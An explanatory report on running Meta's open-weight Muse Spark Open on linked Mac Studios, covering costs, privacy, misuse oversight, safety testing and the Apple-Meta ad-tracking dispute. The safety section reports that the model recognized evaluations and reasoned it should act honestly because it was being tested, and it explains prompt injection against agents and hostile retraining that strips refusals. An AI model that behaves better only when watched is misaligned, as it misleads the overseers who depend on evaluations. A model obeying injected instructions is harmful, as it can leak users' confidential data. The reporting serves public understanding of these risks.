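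Geerling, who tested the 1.5TB cluster on machines borrowed from Apple, wrote that spending almost $40,000 on it would have been impossible to justify. Fernandez recommends renting for anyone who is still testing a product or whose usage varies. Fernandez thinks buying starts to make sense when a company has steady work, needs confidentiality and has staff who already know how to run the system.

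### The case for buying

Confidentiality is the best reason to buy the hardware, and a comparison of token prices doesn't capture its value. Andrew Cunningham's review of the Mac Studio for Ars Technica has an everyday example, a converter for bank statements. If reading a statement took 10,000 tokens and writing the converted version took 5,000, a host would charge about 3.4 cents. Avoiding that charge wouldn't justify spending $44,598, but many people would rather not upload their bank statements.

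Even so, converting a bank statement doesn't necessarily require Muse Spark Open. A hosted model could write a program to do the conversion, using an invented statement as a sample, and the user could then run the program on the real ones without any AI model. A smaller local model might also be good enough. Meta's Muse Glimmer is about 25GB when compressed, so it runs on much cheaper computers. The large model is worth considering when the work is confidential and too difficult for small models, as it might be for a law firm comparing thousands of documents or a company with a large private codebase.

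Owners avoid the rented service's usage limits, but two Macs can handle far less than those limits allow. LiteLLM lists a limit of 3,000 requests per minute for Meta's standard service. A pair of Macs can write at most about 2.2 million tokens a day, which would cost about $9 to rent. The main advantage is that an owner can leave an agent running for days without worrying about the bill.

A local model also keeps working without an internet connection or when a host has problems. Fireworks' *Service Degradation for Muse Spark Open US* (2026) reported degraded performance on 4 November. Renters can usually switch hosts when this happens, so reliability alone is a weak reason to buy. Renting isn't an option on a ship or in a laboratory that doesn't allow outside connections.

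Running the model costs less for people who already own some or all of the machines. A film studio that bought four 256GB Macs for editing could run the model on them overnight and pay only for electricity, about $1.36 per million output tokens at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is less than a third of the hosted price. A laboratory with one 512GB Mac could add a second for $22,299, which halves the amount it has to recover.

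### An Nvidia alternative

An organisation that can't send its data to a host may also consider Nvidia hardware. TechRadar put the price of Nvidia's GB300 DGX Station, a desktop machine with 748GB of memory, at almost $91,100 in autumn 2026, about twice the price of the two Mac Studios.

A single DGX Station can hold the 493GB of compressed weights, so the owner wouldn't have to link two machines. But only part of its memory is fast memory attached to the graphics chip, and the rest is slower and attached to the main processor. Fernandez reports that Meta's NVFP4 version needs at least 700GB of graphics memory on Nvidia systems, more than the DGX Station has. The software would have to keep many of the experts in the slower memory, so a buyer should ask for a speed test with Muse Spark Open before paying twice as much.

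## What Meta can see, and who watches for misuse

When people run Muse Spark Open on their own Macs, Meta doesn't receive their prompts, their files or the model's answers. That protects confidential work, but it also means Meta can't tell when someone is using the model to plan a cyberattack, and can't cut that person off if it finds out.

### Where the data goes

Take the programmer who wants to fix a calendar app's handling of leap years. An agent program reads the app's code, sends the relevant parts to a model along with the request, and gets the changes back. Who receives all this depends on where the model runs:

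| | Muse Spark Open on one's own Macs | Muse Spark Open from a hosting company | Meta's Muse agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Stays on the Macs | Goes to the host | Goes to Meta |
| Files | Stay on the Macs | The host gets the parts the agent sends | Meta gets the parts the agent sends |
| Answer | Stays on the Macs | The host generates it | Meta generates it |
| Who could keep a record | The owner | The host and any reseller | Meta |

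Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, told Axios that Meta has "no control or visibility" over what developers do with the model (Fried, 2026, *"Mommy and daddy" play nice*).

Running Muse Spark on private Macs does not itself send prompts to Meta. The weights are files of numbers and contain no program that could connect to Meta. MLX uses them to turn tokens into scores for the next token, and because MLX is open source, anyone can check what else it does. To see a prompt, Meta would need to have its own software on the Macs or get the data from another company. Owners who don't want to rely on Wang's word can disconnect the Macs from the internet, and the model will still answer.

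Never sending prompts to a company protects them better than relying on its promise not to keep them. The company can change its policy, and a court can order it to keep the prompts anyway.

When a hosting company runs the model, encryption protects the prompt in transit, but the host has to decrypt it before the model can process it. Some hosts also keep processed text for a while, which lets them offer a discount on cached input. A prompt sent through a reseller such as OpenRouter passes through two companies. Each company's terms determine how long it keeps the text and whether its staff can read it.

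Meta doesn't need to be involved in this case either, because the host runs its own copy of the weights. But a host could share usage data with Meta if the two agreed to it, so here the customer depends on the host's promise not to. Anyone who chooses a host mainly to keep data away from Meta has reason to ask about this before signing up.

### Meta's own agent

The Muse agent runs in the cloud, so Meta receives the requests and whatever material the agent sends to the model, which can be quite personal. *苹果和Meta和好了，是AI逼的*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the agent cancels unused subscriptions and bargains over prices for its users. It also reports that Jason Aten, a columnist at the business magazine Inc., accused the agent of reading private messages on his Mac. On 2 October, two weeks before the release of Muse Spark Open, Apple responded that macOS would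 alert users when an AI asks to read data on their Mac.

A program can read a message on a Mac without sending it to Meta, but an agent whose model is in the cloud has to send the model any text it works with. Users would learn from Apple's alert that a program is requesting their data, but not necessarily where the data will go next.

On its developer site, Meta promotes the smaller Muse Glimmer for local use and says that an agent that manages a schedule, drafts replies and organizes files "needs deep access to your context". That is a good reason to run an agent locally. But running Muse Spark Open locally doesn't protect someone who also has the Muse agent on the same Mac, because the Muse agent can still send out data that Muse Spark Open keeps private.

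### What can still leave the desk

Meta's copy of the weights is gated on Hugging Face, according to Mixpeek, a company that sells tools for searching files. This normally means that users must log in, accept the publisher's conditions and agree to share their username and email address with the publisher. Meta may therefore know who downloaded its copy, but it can't see what they did with it afterwards. People can also get the weights elsewhere, such as from Unsloth's converted copy or a friend's hard drive.

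Once the weights are on disk, MLX LM can load them from a folder. If the owner gives the model's Hugging Face name instead, the software may contact the site at each start to look for newer files. That request shows that someone is starting the model, but it doesn't include any prompts.

Agents can send out a lot more. If the model looks up the documentation for a calendar library, the search company gets the query, and every website the model visits gets the Macs' internet address. A search about leap years is harmless, but if a law firm's agent searches for two companies' names and the word "merger", it may reveal the secret the firm bought the Macs to protect. Building an app often involves downloading code libraries, and an agent with access to email or GitHub can send out entire files.

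An agent can also be tricked into doing so. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that the first closed model was susceptible to such attacks when working as an agent, as many competing models are. Muse Spark Open is a later version with more safety training, which may have made it less susceptible. Running it at home gives no protection, because the hidden instructions are in the material the agent reads. The safest approach is to block the agent's internet access while it works on confidential files.

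Muse Code is Meta's own software, so it is the most obvious way for data to get back to Meta. Meta says its test jobs ran "entirely on-device". That covers the model's work on the app and the video, but leaves open whether Muse Code also checks an account, reports crashes or counts how often people use each feature. Many coding tools do some of this unless the user turns it off. A buyer with strict requirements should check Muse Code's settings and privacy terms, then use a firewall to see which connections it makes. They could instead use a different agent program, preferably an open-source one, with MLX LM's server.

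In an office, whoever runs the local server can record what other people type, so employees' prompts may be hidden from Meta but not from their employer.

### Who could notice misuse

Suppose someone wants to break into a hospital's computers and asks a model for help in 40 separate requests, most of which look harmless by themselves. If the requests go to Meta's service, Meta can notice the pattern, suspend the account and block similar requests from other people. A company that hosts Muse Spark Open could do much the same if it checks. If the attacker runs the model on private Macs, nobody else can notice the pattern.

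Fried raises the objection that releasing the model would let people remove the safeguards Meta trained into it without anyone knowing. The main examples of misuse are cyberattacks and biological threats.

Meta can't take the model back either. It could delete the weights from its own pages, but that wouldn't remove Unsloth's copy or the ones on people's drives. If researchers found a serious flaw, Meta could publish a corrected version, but anyone who wanted to exploit the flaw would keep the old one. The licence forbids some uses, but Meta can enforce it only if it learns about a violation.

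European law still holds the developer responsible to some extent. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover frontier models, the most capable ones. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so Muse Spark Open would reach that level after about 40 trillion tokens. Meta's announcement doesn't say how many tokens were used, but 40 trillion is plausible for a model of this size.

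Developers of such models must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. When a model runs on other people's computers, Meta would probably have to rely on victims, the police or the news to learn of an incident.

### Meta's safety case

Meta replies that it made the model itself safer. It says in its announcement that the additional safety training produced "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". Meta also tested the model under its Superintelligence Scaling Framework, its rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and reports that the model met the thresholds. It refers readers to the model card, the technical description published with the weights, for detailed results, and promises a full evaluation report.

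An earlier set of rules, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, gives an idea of what such tests involve. It covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways people can't stop. Meta used the framework for the closed version 1.1, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*.

A model can pass this kind of test because it lacks the expertise to do something dangerous, or because it has the expertise but refuses. The difference matters far more for an open model than for a closed one, because anyone with the weights can train them further, and that training can weaken refusals much more easily than it can add missing expertise.

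Meta relied on both when it launched the first Muse Spark in April. For cybersecurity and loss of control, it concluded that the model didn't show the autonomous ability or the dangerous tendencies that a serious incident would require. For biological and chemical weapons, it pointed to the model's strong refusals, which it credited to filtered training data, safety training and guardrails in the system around the model. People who download Muse Spark Open don't get those guardrails.

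In June, Meta judged its "multi-layered mitigations" adequate for releasing another closed model inside its chatbot, Meta AI (*Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, 2026). That judgment also doesn't automatically apply to a copy that lacks some of those layers.

The most informative test would be to remove the model's refusals under controlled conditions and measure how dangerous the result is. OpenAI did this in 2025 for its open-weight model gpt-oss, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. It trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still fell short of o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered. Meta didn't say in its announcement whether it ran a comparable test on Muse Spark Open. Without one, "strong safeguards" describes only how the model behaves as released, not how it would behave after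 someone deliberately altered it.

### Tests by outsiders

No outside group appears to have published a safety test of Muse Spark Open, but outsiders contributed to tests of the first closed Muse Spark, with mixed results.

One benchmark, from the University of Maryland, puts a model under pressure, for example by limiting its resources, and records whether it chooses a dangerous tool. Its 5,874 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security and self-proliferation, in which an AI spreads copies of itself. According to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, Muse Spark was less inclined to take harmful actions than other leading models. This result is reassuring about what the model does on its own initiative, but it is little evidence of what a person could get it to do after altering it.

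Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, found that Muse Spark often recognized that it was being tested. According to Meta's safety report, its rate of "evaluation awareness" was the highest Apollo had observed. In some cases the model called the scenario an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its scores will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. Muse Spark Open comes from the same family, so a good evaluation report should say whether it does this too.

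### How long the safeguards last

The best available evidence suggests that the timing of a developer's safeguards matters a great deal. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering dangerous biology out of an open-weight model's training data with suppressing it after training. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with existing post-training safeguards, and their other abilities didn't suffer.

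The study is a limited guide to Meta's model. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters, less than 1 percent of Muse Spark Open's total. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or let them search for it, and Muse Spark Open was built to work with search tools.

If Meta filtered the open model's training data as it did for the first Muse Spark, the protection against biological misuse may last longer than the model's refusals. Filtering is much less useful for cybersecurity, because attackers can use the same knowledge of how software fails that programmers need to fix it. A model without that knowledge would be a poor coding assistant.

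Meta also can't block hostile retraining without giving up one of the main benefits of an open model. When Meta released the weights, PyTorch released support for two common kinds of further training. An accounting firm could use these to teach the model its own conventions, but the software can't distinguish that from hostile retraining.

### How much the Macs add to the risk

The Mac setup probably adds little to the risk of releasing the weights. Two suitable Macs cost more than $40,000, and anyone can instead rent a data-centre server that holds the same model and runs it much faster. At an assumed $40 an hour, the price of the two Macs would cover about 1,100 hours of rental. Renting has an even bigger advantage for altering the model, which generally takes more computing power than running it.

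The Macs let a criminal work in secret. Renting a server creates an account and a payment record, and the company that rents it out can respond to a complaint or a court order, even if it doesn't normally look at what its customers run. A pair of Macs without an internet connection leaves little record beyond the receipt for buying them. They might still be too slow for someone planning a large cyberattack, but speed would be much less of an obstacle for someone who needed good answers to a few questions about a pathogen.

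The release may add little risk, because a capable attacker could already download stronger models, namely the best Chinese open-weight ones, which Lambert ranks above Meta's. This is a fair argument, but any developer can make it by pointing to other developers' models, so the capability of open models keeps rising while each release looks harmless. It also assumes that the other models are about as easy to misuse as Muse Spark Open, which nobody has shown.

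Mark Zuckerberg's case for open models also rests on a balance of power, which he calls "the foundation of safety" in *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues there that concentrating powerful AI in a few institutions is itself dangerous. In August, he said it would be "a mistake to restrict" the open-source ecosystem, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Meta adds in its announcement that open releases help safety research, since outsiders can study the weights directly.

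The balance-of-power argument works better for cybersecurity than for biology. A hospital with enough staff and time can use the same model to find and fix its security weaknesses before an attacker exploits them, but having a copy of the model doesn't protect anyone from an infection. Zuckerberg has accepted that there are limits to openness, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta has kept its stronger Wonder models closed, though it also has commercial reasons for doing so.

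The price of the Macs is a temporary barrier. If memory becomes cheap again, far more people will be able to afford a machine that can run Muse Spark Open privately. They will use the weights Meta released in October 2026, with whatever safeguards those weights still have.

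## The 2021 fight over ad tracking

In 2026, Apple helped people run one of Meta's models without sending Meta any data. Five years earlier, the two companies had fought in public over how much data Meta could collect through iPhones. In April 2021, Apple began enforcing App Tracking Transparency, a rule that requires apps to get permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta, called Facebook until October 2021, earned almost all its money from advertising. It later estimated the rule would cost it about $10 billion in 2022.

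### What an app loses when someone refuses

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a string of letters and digits that is the same for every app on the phone. If two apps read it, their companies can tell that they share a customer. Apple introduced the identifier in 2012 with a setting to limit its use, but *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026) notes that few people changed the setting. Apps could therefore track most people by default.

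App Tracking Transparency reversed the default by requiring apps to ask permission before they get the identifier. The standard prompt has two buttons, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". If the person refuses, the app gets a string of zeros instead. It can't ask again unless the person reinstalls it, and it can't withhold features from people who refuse. People can also refuse every app at once with a switch in the phone's settings.

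A refusal also rules out other ways of linking data. Apple's developer video *Explore App Tracking Transparency* uses the example of Pal About, an imaginary app that helps people find places nearby. Pal About doesn't need permission to show a breakfast ad to someone who searched it for waffles, or to use data from another app by the same company showing that the person likes tacos. But it needs permission to use data from another company's food delivery app showing that the person orders late at night, even if the two companies match their records by email address. Apple bans fingerprinting, which identifies a phone by details such as its settings and network connection, even if the person agrees to tracking.

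Under this definition, Meta can combine what someone does on Facebook with what they do on Instagram without asking, because it owns both. But it needs permission for information from other companies' apps and websites, including most of the places where people buy things.

### One advertisement, from tap to purchase

Suppose a small shop spends $5,000 on Facebook ads for running shoes, and 100 people buy a pair as a result. One of them sees the ad in the Facebook app on Monday, taps it and installs the shop's app. On Wednesday she buys the shoes in the shop's app.

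Before the change, the Facebook app recorded her phone's identifier when she tapped the ad. The shop's app contained Facebook software that sent Facebook the same identifier along with the purchase. Facebook could match the identifiers and tell the shop that its ad had led to a sale. It also learned a little more about who buys these shoes, which helped it choose who should see the ad next.

After the change, Facebook can make that match only if she allows tracking in both apps. Otherwise, Apple's rules don't let the companies connect the tap Facebook recorded on Monday with the sale the shop recorded on Wednesday. She still sees ads on Facebook, but Facebook can no longer use her purchase to choose them.

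Kraft and colleagues, whose research Rijo cites, estimated that the share of US users whom apps could track fell from 72.6 percent to 17.9 percent. If those shares applied to the shop's customers, Facebook could have linked about 73 of the 100 sales to the ad before the change and about 18 afterwards. The ad would have seemed to cost $68 per sale before the change and $278 afterwards, although the real cost was $50 both times. A shop that trusted these figures might cancel an ad that was working.

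The real cost would probably rise too. With fewer known buyers to learn from, Facebook would show the ad to more people who don't want running shoes.

Apple offered a substitute called SKAdNetwork, which lets companies such as Facebook learn that an ad led someone to install an app, but not which phone it was. The reports arrive late, give only rough information about what people do in the app, and leave out details when too few people respond, so they are least useful to small advertisers.

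### Newspaper advertisements and a delayed rule

Apple announced the rule at its developer conference on 22 June 2020. On 3 September, after developers including Facebook objected, it postponed enforcement until 2021. Human rights and privacy groups then criticized the delay. According to Fortune (2020), Apple defended the delay in a November letter to the groups, in which it also accused Facebook of a growing "disregard for user privacy".

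Facebook replied with full-page ads in The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post on 16 and 17 December. In the first, Facebook said it was "standing up to Apple for small businesses everywhere". In the second, it said Apple's update would change the internet "for the worse", as Axios' *Facebook goes to war with Apple over ad privacy* (2020) reports.

Facebook argued that small companies depend on personalized ads because they can't afford to advertise to everyone. Its statement of 16 December 2020, *Speaking Up for Small Businesses*, added that such ads keep apps free. Facebook also accused Apple of acting out of self-interest. Apple takes a commission when people pay for many apps and subscriptions but generally gets no share of an app's advertising revenue, so it stood to gain if developers started charging. Apple also sold its own ads, which didn't need the new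 prompt.

Input quotes Facebook's advertisement as claiming that the average small advertiser would lose over 60 percent of its sales for every dollar spent. The number was misleading because it was an estimate for ads with no personalization at all, and Facebook didn't expect the rule to go that far. Innovation Village reproduces a passage in which Facebook wrote that it anticipated "a move in that direction over the longer term".

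Some Facebook employees disliked the campaign. An engineer wrote on an internal message board that the company seemed to be "hiding behind people with a sympathetic message", according to BuzzFeed News. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took Apple's side and called a request for consent before tracking "an obvious baseline".

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, wrote on Twitter on 17 December that people should have a choice over the data companies collect about them. He added that Facebook could keep tracking people as before, as long as it asked them first. Facebook expected most people to say no, so it showed its own screen alongside Apple's prompt to explain why they should agree.

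Apple began enforcing its ad-tracking permission rule with iOS 14.5 on 26 April 2021. Rijo reports early estimates that 11 to 15 percent of people agreed to be tracked.

### The $10 billion estimate and Meta's recovery

On 2 February 2022, Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, told investors that the changes to iOS would reduce the company's revenue that year by "on the order of $10 billion", or about 8.5 percent of its 2021 revenue. Wehner also suggested that the rule favoured Google, because Apple did not apply it to web browsers in the same way as to apps, and Google pays Apple billions of dollars a year for its place in Apple's browser.

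Meta's shares fell 26 percent the next day, and the company lost more than $230 billion in market value. The tracking rule was only one reason, as Meta had also reported the first fall in Facebook's daily users and forecast weak growth.

Meta's revenue fell about 1 percent, from $117.9 billion in 2021 to $116.6 billion in 2022, after growing 37 percent the year before. With the $10 billion Meta estimated it lost to Apple's rule, revenue would have grown about 7 percent. If that estimate was right, the rule explains less than a quarter of the slowdown. TikTok was also competing for people's time, the pandemic boom in online shopping had ended, and a strong dollar reduced the value of foreign sales.

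Nobody outside Meta can check the $10 billion figure directly, because it compares actual revenue with what Meta would have earned without the rule. Meta had some reason to choose a high figure, since it was blaming Apple for disappointing results, but a company that exaggerates its losses to investors risks a lawsuit.

Meta then put more money into AI that estimates how many sales an ad produced when it can't observe them all. The AI also uses people's activity on Facebook and Instagram to predict who will respond to an ad. In 2022 Meta introduced Advantage+ shopping campaigns, in which its software makes most of the decisions about who sees an ad. According to heise online's *Reject app tracking*, Facebook complained of billions in losses but was eventually able to change its advertising system.

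Meta's revenue rose to $134.9 billion in 2023 and $164.5 billion in 2024. Advertisers based in China, including the shopping companies Temu and Shein, contributed about 5 of the 16 percentage points of growth in 2023, so better technology wasn't the only cause. Meta's estimate could still have been right despite the recovery, since the company might have earned even more without Apple's rule.

### Small advertisers and tracking

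The best support for Meta's argument about small businesses comes from a large experiment on its own platform. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022), a working paper by Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, compared ads that Meta targeted with and without data from other apps and websites. Without that data, the typical advertiser's cost of gaining one additional customer rose about 37 percent, from $43.88 to $60.19. Small advertisers lost more than large ones. Some of the researchers worked at Meta. The experiment removed all the outside data, whereas Apple's rule removes only part of it, so the rule's effect should be smaller.

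*Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor et al., 2024) found that, after the rule took effect, online shops that had relied heavily on Meta's ads lost revenue compared with shops that hadn't, and that smaller shops suffered most. Facebook's 60 percent was a poor forecast, but its basic claim that the rule would hurt small advertisers holds up fairly well.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that developers would start charging for free apps. PPC Land (2026) describes a four-year study by the economist Reinhold Kesler that compared Apple's App Store with Google's. The rule made apps only 0.071 percentage points more likely to charge an upfront price, or about 7 more apps in every 10,000.

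The fall in trackable users shows that the rule did much of what Apple intended, but companies found ways around it. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the change. Most apps still contained tracking software after the change, and a few used a company's servers to give each phone a new shared identifier, the kind of fingerprinting Apple bans.

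More people now agree to tracking than in 2021, but most still refuse. PPC Land reports that 38 percent agreed in the first quarter of 2026, citing Adjust, a company that measures advertising.

### How European authorities ruled

European competition authorities examined whether Apple had used a privacy rule to favour itself. They mostly objected to how Apple carried out the rule, not to the idea of asking people for permission to track them.

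European privacy law already required many apps to get consent before using personal data for advertising. Apple's prompt didn't meet the legal requirements, so these apps also had to show their own. Users had to agree twice to allow tracking but refuse only once to prevent it. If 60 percent of people agreed to each prompt and their two answers were unrelated, only 36 percent would agree to both. In practice, people who agree once are more likely to agree again, so the share would be higher.

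Apple didn't ask permission for its own personalized ads until September 2021, and since then it has asked once. Apple says these ads don't involve tracking because they don't use the identifier or combine data from different companies. This fits Apple's definition of tracking, which also exempts ads that Facebook bases only on activity in its own apps. But Apple wrote the definition, and few other companies have as much data of their own.

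France issued the first fine, €150 million, in March 2025. Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising* finds that Apple's system is neither necessary nor proportionate for protecting personal data, and that Apple treated itself differently from other publishers. France's data protection authority had advised that small changes could remove the double request without weakening privacy. Apple appealed, and the Paris Court of Appeal had still not ruled on the main questions in April 2026, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

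The Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple €98.6 million that December. In its announcement, the authority based the fine on the double request, which it considered out of proportion to Apple's aims, and didn't accuse Apple of favouring its own ads. *Apple fined €98m in Italy for abusive app-tracking rules* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2025) reports that Apple said it would appeal this fine too.

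Germany's preliminary view came closest to Facebook's original complaint. It held that Apple's prompt for other companies' apps steered people towards refusing, while the prompt for Apple's own ads steered them towards agreeing. The first prompt showed a warning hand and used the word "tracking", while the second used the phrase "personalised advertising". *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a comment pointing out that refusal was the top button in the first prompt and the bottom one in the second.

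Apple rejected this assessment but agreed in August 2026 to change both prompts. The case ended with binding commitments, no fine and no formal finding of an infringement, as PPC Land explains. *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach* (2026), a statement from ZAW, one of the advertising associations that had complained, wrongly presents the result as a finding that Apple broke the law.

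Poland followed on 19 October 2026, four days after Meta released Muse Spark Open. Its authority concluded that the rule may have disadvantaged independent developers, and Apple committed to neutral wording there too, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026). Romania has been investigating since October 2023.

| Country | Outcome | Did the authority conclude that Apple favoured itself? |
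|---|---|---|
| France, March 2025 | €150 million fine | Yes, as part of a wider finding |
| Italy, December 2025 | €98.6 million fine | No, the fine rests on the double request |
| Germany, August 2026 | Binding changes, no fine | Only in a preliminary view |
| Poland, October 2026 | Binding changes | It found a possible disadvantage for other developers |

These decisions only partly support Meta. They mainly concern publishers, which sell advertising space in their apps, whereas Facebook's campaign was about small businesses that buy ads. The French authority found that small publishers suffered most because they have little data of their own. It also cited one advertising company's view that Meta and Google were better placed to cope.

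In November 2025, Apple blamed lobbying by the data tracking industry for the investigations and warned that it might have to withdraw the feature in Europe (MacRumors, *Apple Faces Polish Antitrust Probe Over App Tracking Transparency*, 2025). It kept the feature but redesigned the prompt. From iOS 27.2, apps in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania can show only the new version, which asks to "link your app activity" with other companies' data and offers the buttons "Allow" and "Reject". Developers elsewhere in the EU can choose it (Rijo, *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*, 2026). Apps throughout the EU will also be able to ask again after a year. That could give Meta more data, but the head of the German authority said that higher consent rates were not the aim.

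### Cook and Zuckerberg

The two chief executives had criticized each other long before the rule. In March 2018, Facebook was in trouble because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. An interviewer asked Cook what he would do in Mark Zuckerberg's position, and Cook replied, "I wouldn't be in this situation." In a podcast a few days later, Zuckerberg called the idea that a free service can't care about its users "extremely glib".

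The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the exchange, reported in February 2021 that Zuckerberg had reacted more strongly in private, telling his team, "We need to inflict pain" on Apple. According to The New York Times, Cook told Zuckerberg at a meeting in 2019 that Facebook should delete the information it had collected about people outside its main apps. App Tracking Transparency later restricted much the same kind of data.

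Facebook and Apple also disagreed about money. TechCentral notes that Zuckerberg criticized the price of Apple's phones in 2020, and that Facebook joined other companies in attacking the 30 percent fee Apple charges on many in-app purchases.

Zuckerberg kept making similar complaints after Meta's advertising recovered. On Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025, he said that Apple hadn't "invented anything great in a while" and was living off the iPhone. He objected to its fees and its limits on how other companies' devices connect to iPhones, and guessed that Meta would make about twice as much profit without Apple's "random rules".

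## How the two companies came to cooperate, and how it was read

Twenty-one months after that podcast, Zuckerberg publicly thanked Apple's chief executive for helping a Meta model run well on Macs. Almost everything outsiders know about the collaboration's origins comes from Meta, mainly from launch-day interviews with Alexandr Wang. MacDailyNews' *Apple and Meta partner to run massive Muse AI model locally* (2026) presents the news as a joint announcement, but the only Apple comment on the collaboration that Rijo found was John Ternus's reply to Zuckerberg on X.

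### Who brought the companies together

Wang told Fried that the two companies had been working together for several months and that Daniel Gross had "played a really big role" in getting them to do so. Gross had sold a start-up to Apple and worked on machine learning there before joining Meta's superintelligence team in 2025, according to an essay by the technology outlet GeekPark on 华尔街见闻. According to 董's *苹果与Meta合作，要在Mac上运行Muse*, which relays CNBC's report of 15 October, Zuckerberg had recruited Gross and Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, while rebuilding Meta's AI work.

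Someone who has worked at both companies is a plausible go-between, but the credit comes from a colleague, and nobody at Apple appears to have confirmed it. Neither company seems to have said which approached the other first or who at Apple dealt with Gross.

The collaboration built on work that Meta and Apple were already doing separately. In April, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that Meta intended to release a version of the model under an open-source licence, so Meta would probably have published weights even without Apple. In August, Apple was already advertising linked Mac Studios as a way to load the largest open-weight models available.

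### Whether the new chief executive made the difference

Ternus succeeded Tim Cook on 1 September 2026, six weeks before the release, and several commentators connect the two events. 董 writes that relations began to ease after Ternus took over. GeekPark's first explanation for the reconciliation is that Cook, who had traded insults with Zuckerberg for years, no longer ran Apple. AppleInsider's *Meta exec touts newfound Apple love-in amid AI tech power shift* (2026) reports that a Meta executive hinted in December that the change of leadership might be part of the reason.

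The dates don't fit well with the explanation that Cook's departure made the project possible. Going by Wang's "several months," the work began while Cook was still chief executive, in mid-August if the phrase means only two months or in June if it means four. Cook also stayed on after stepping down in September, as executive chairman.

Ternus could have helped before his promotion, when he ran Apple's hardware engineering, including the Mac Studio. Apple had disclosed the handover by May, so anyone at Apple who wanted to work with Meta over the summer would have known that his opinion would soon matter most. This is a guess based on the timing, though, and no published account describes what he did on the project.

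Apple's change of chief executive explains the tone between the companies better than it explains their work together. Wang joined in the chief executives' friendly posts on X, writing "great doing business with you john apple", a play on Donald Trump once calling Cook "Tim Apple". *Apple and Meta Join Forces to Run Massive AI Model* (Quintet, 2026) describes the friendliness as a surprise to everyone. The same exchange is hard to imagine with Cook, who had used Facebook as his example of how not to treat people's data. Wang had less past conflict to overcome, and told CNBC that most of the bad feeling predated his arrival at Meta.

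### What Apple gets out of it

Apple put the 512GB Mac Studio on sale 13 days after Meta's announcement. Few people had an obvious use for a $22,299 desktop computer before the announcement gave them one. GeekPark calls the collaboration the best possible warm-up for the machine.

The sales can't matter much to Apple. A thousand pairs of Mac Studios would bring in about $44.6 million, or 0.04 percent of the $111 billion Apple took in during one record quarter this year. The demonstration is more valuable to Apple as publicity for its chips, for MLX and for the idea that serious AI work can happen on a Mac.

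Apple had reason to want that publicity. It had released a new version of Siri in September, and 董 reports that many people considered it inferior to the leading labs' chatbots and agents. According to GeekPark, Apple's earlier deals with OpenAI and Google had also left it doing little more than connecting users to other companies' cloud services. Meta gave Apple something to advertise that only the Mac could offer, a very large model that runs on the user's desk and keeps the data there.

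The claim "only the Mac" goes too far, given Nvidia's DGX Station. Apple had also already shown Kimi 2.6, a huge Chinese model, running on linked Macs. Meta, which had spent years attacking Apple, contributed a large American model and public praise.

The collaboration does not improve Siri, and it offers nothing to people with an iPhone or an ordinary Mac. If Apple's main problem is that its own AI is behind, this project lets it draw attention away from that problem without solving it.

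### What Meta gets out of it

A model on someone else's Mac shows no ads and sends back no data, so Meta's gains have to be indirect.

Wang gave CNBC the clearest commercial reason. He expected many companies and developers to try the model on a small scale and then look for ways to expand their use. Some would presumably move to Meta's paid service, and others would rent Muse Spark Open from larger hosts, which need an agreement with Meta. A programmer who only runs the model on Macs is worth very little to Meta directly.

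GeekPark sums up the deal as a match between Apple, which has hardware but no model, and Meta, which has AI but no way to reach users. That is fair enough for Apple but too broad for Meta, whose apps already reach billions of people. Meta has been much weaker among professional programmers, many of whom work on Macs, and they are the users a coding model needs.

Meta also wanted to be noticed in a crowded month, and a model that runs on desktop computers is easier to remember than one that scores a few points higher on an index. Fried lists new open-weight releases from Nvidia, Reflection AI and Mistral within about two weeks of Meta's, and says that such models offer an alternative to the Chinese AI ecosystem. That matters to companies that would rather not depend on a Chinese developer, even though the best Chinese models score higher.

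Fried thinks the setup could give businesses an alternative to Nvidia's chips and to the leading labs' closed models, and 董 calls it a potential challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic. The threat to these companies is doubtful for now because renting is much cheaper for nearly everyone, and the hosts mostly use data-centre chips, including Nvidia's.

### A détente, a sales campaign or another partnership

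Fried calls the collaboration a "striking détente" and argues that the companies haven't settled their differences but no longer let them block projects that suit both sides. Running the model locally helps, because Apple can promote it without handing anyone's prompts to Meta. Emarat Al Youm (2026), an Emirati newspaper that draws on Semafor's reporting, similarly treats the project as a sign that AI is turning old rivals into allies.

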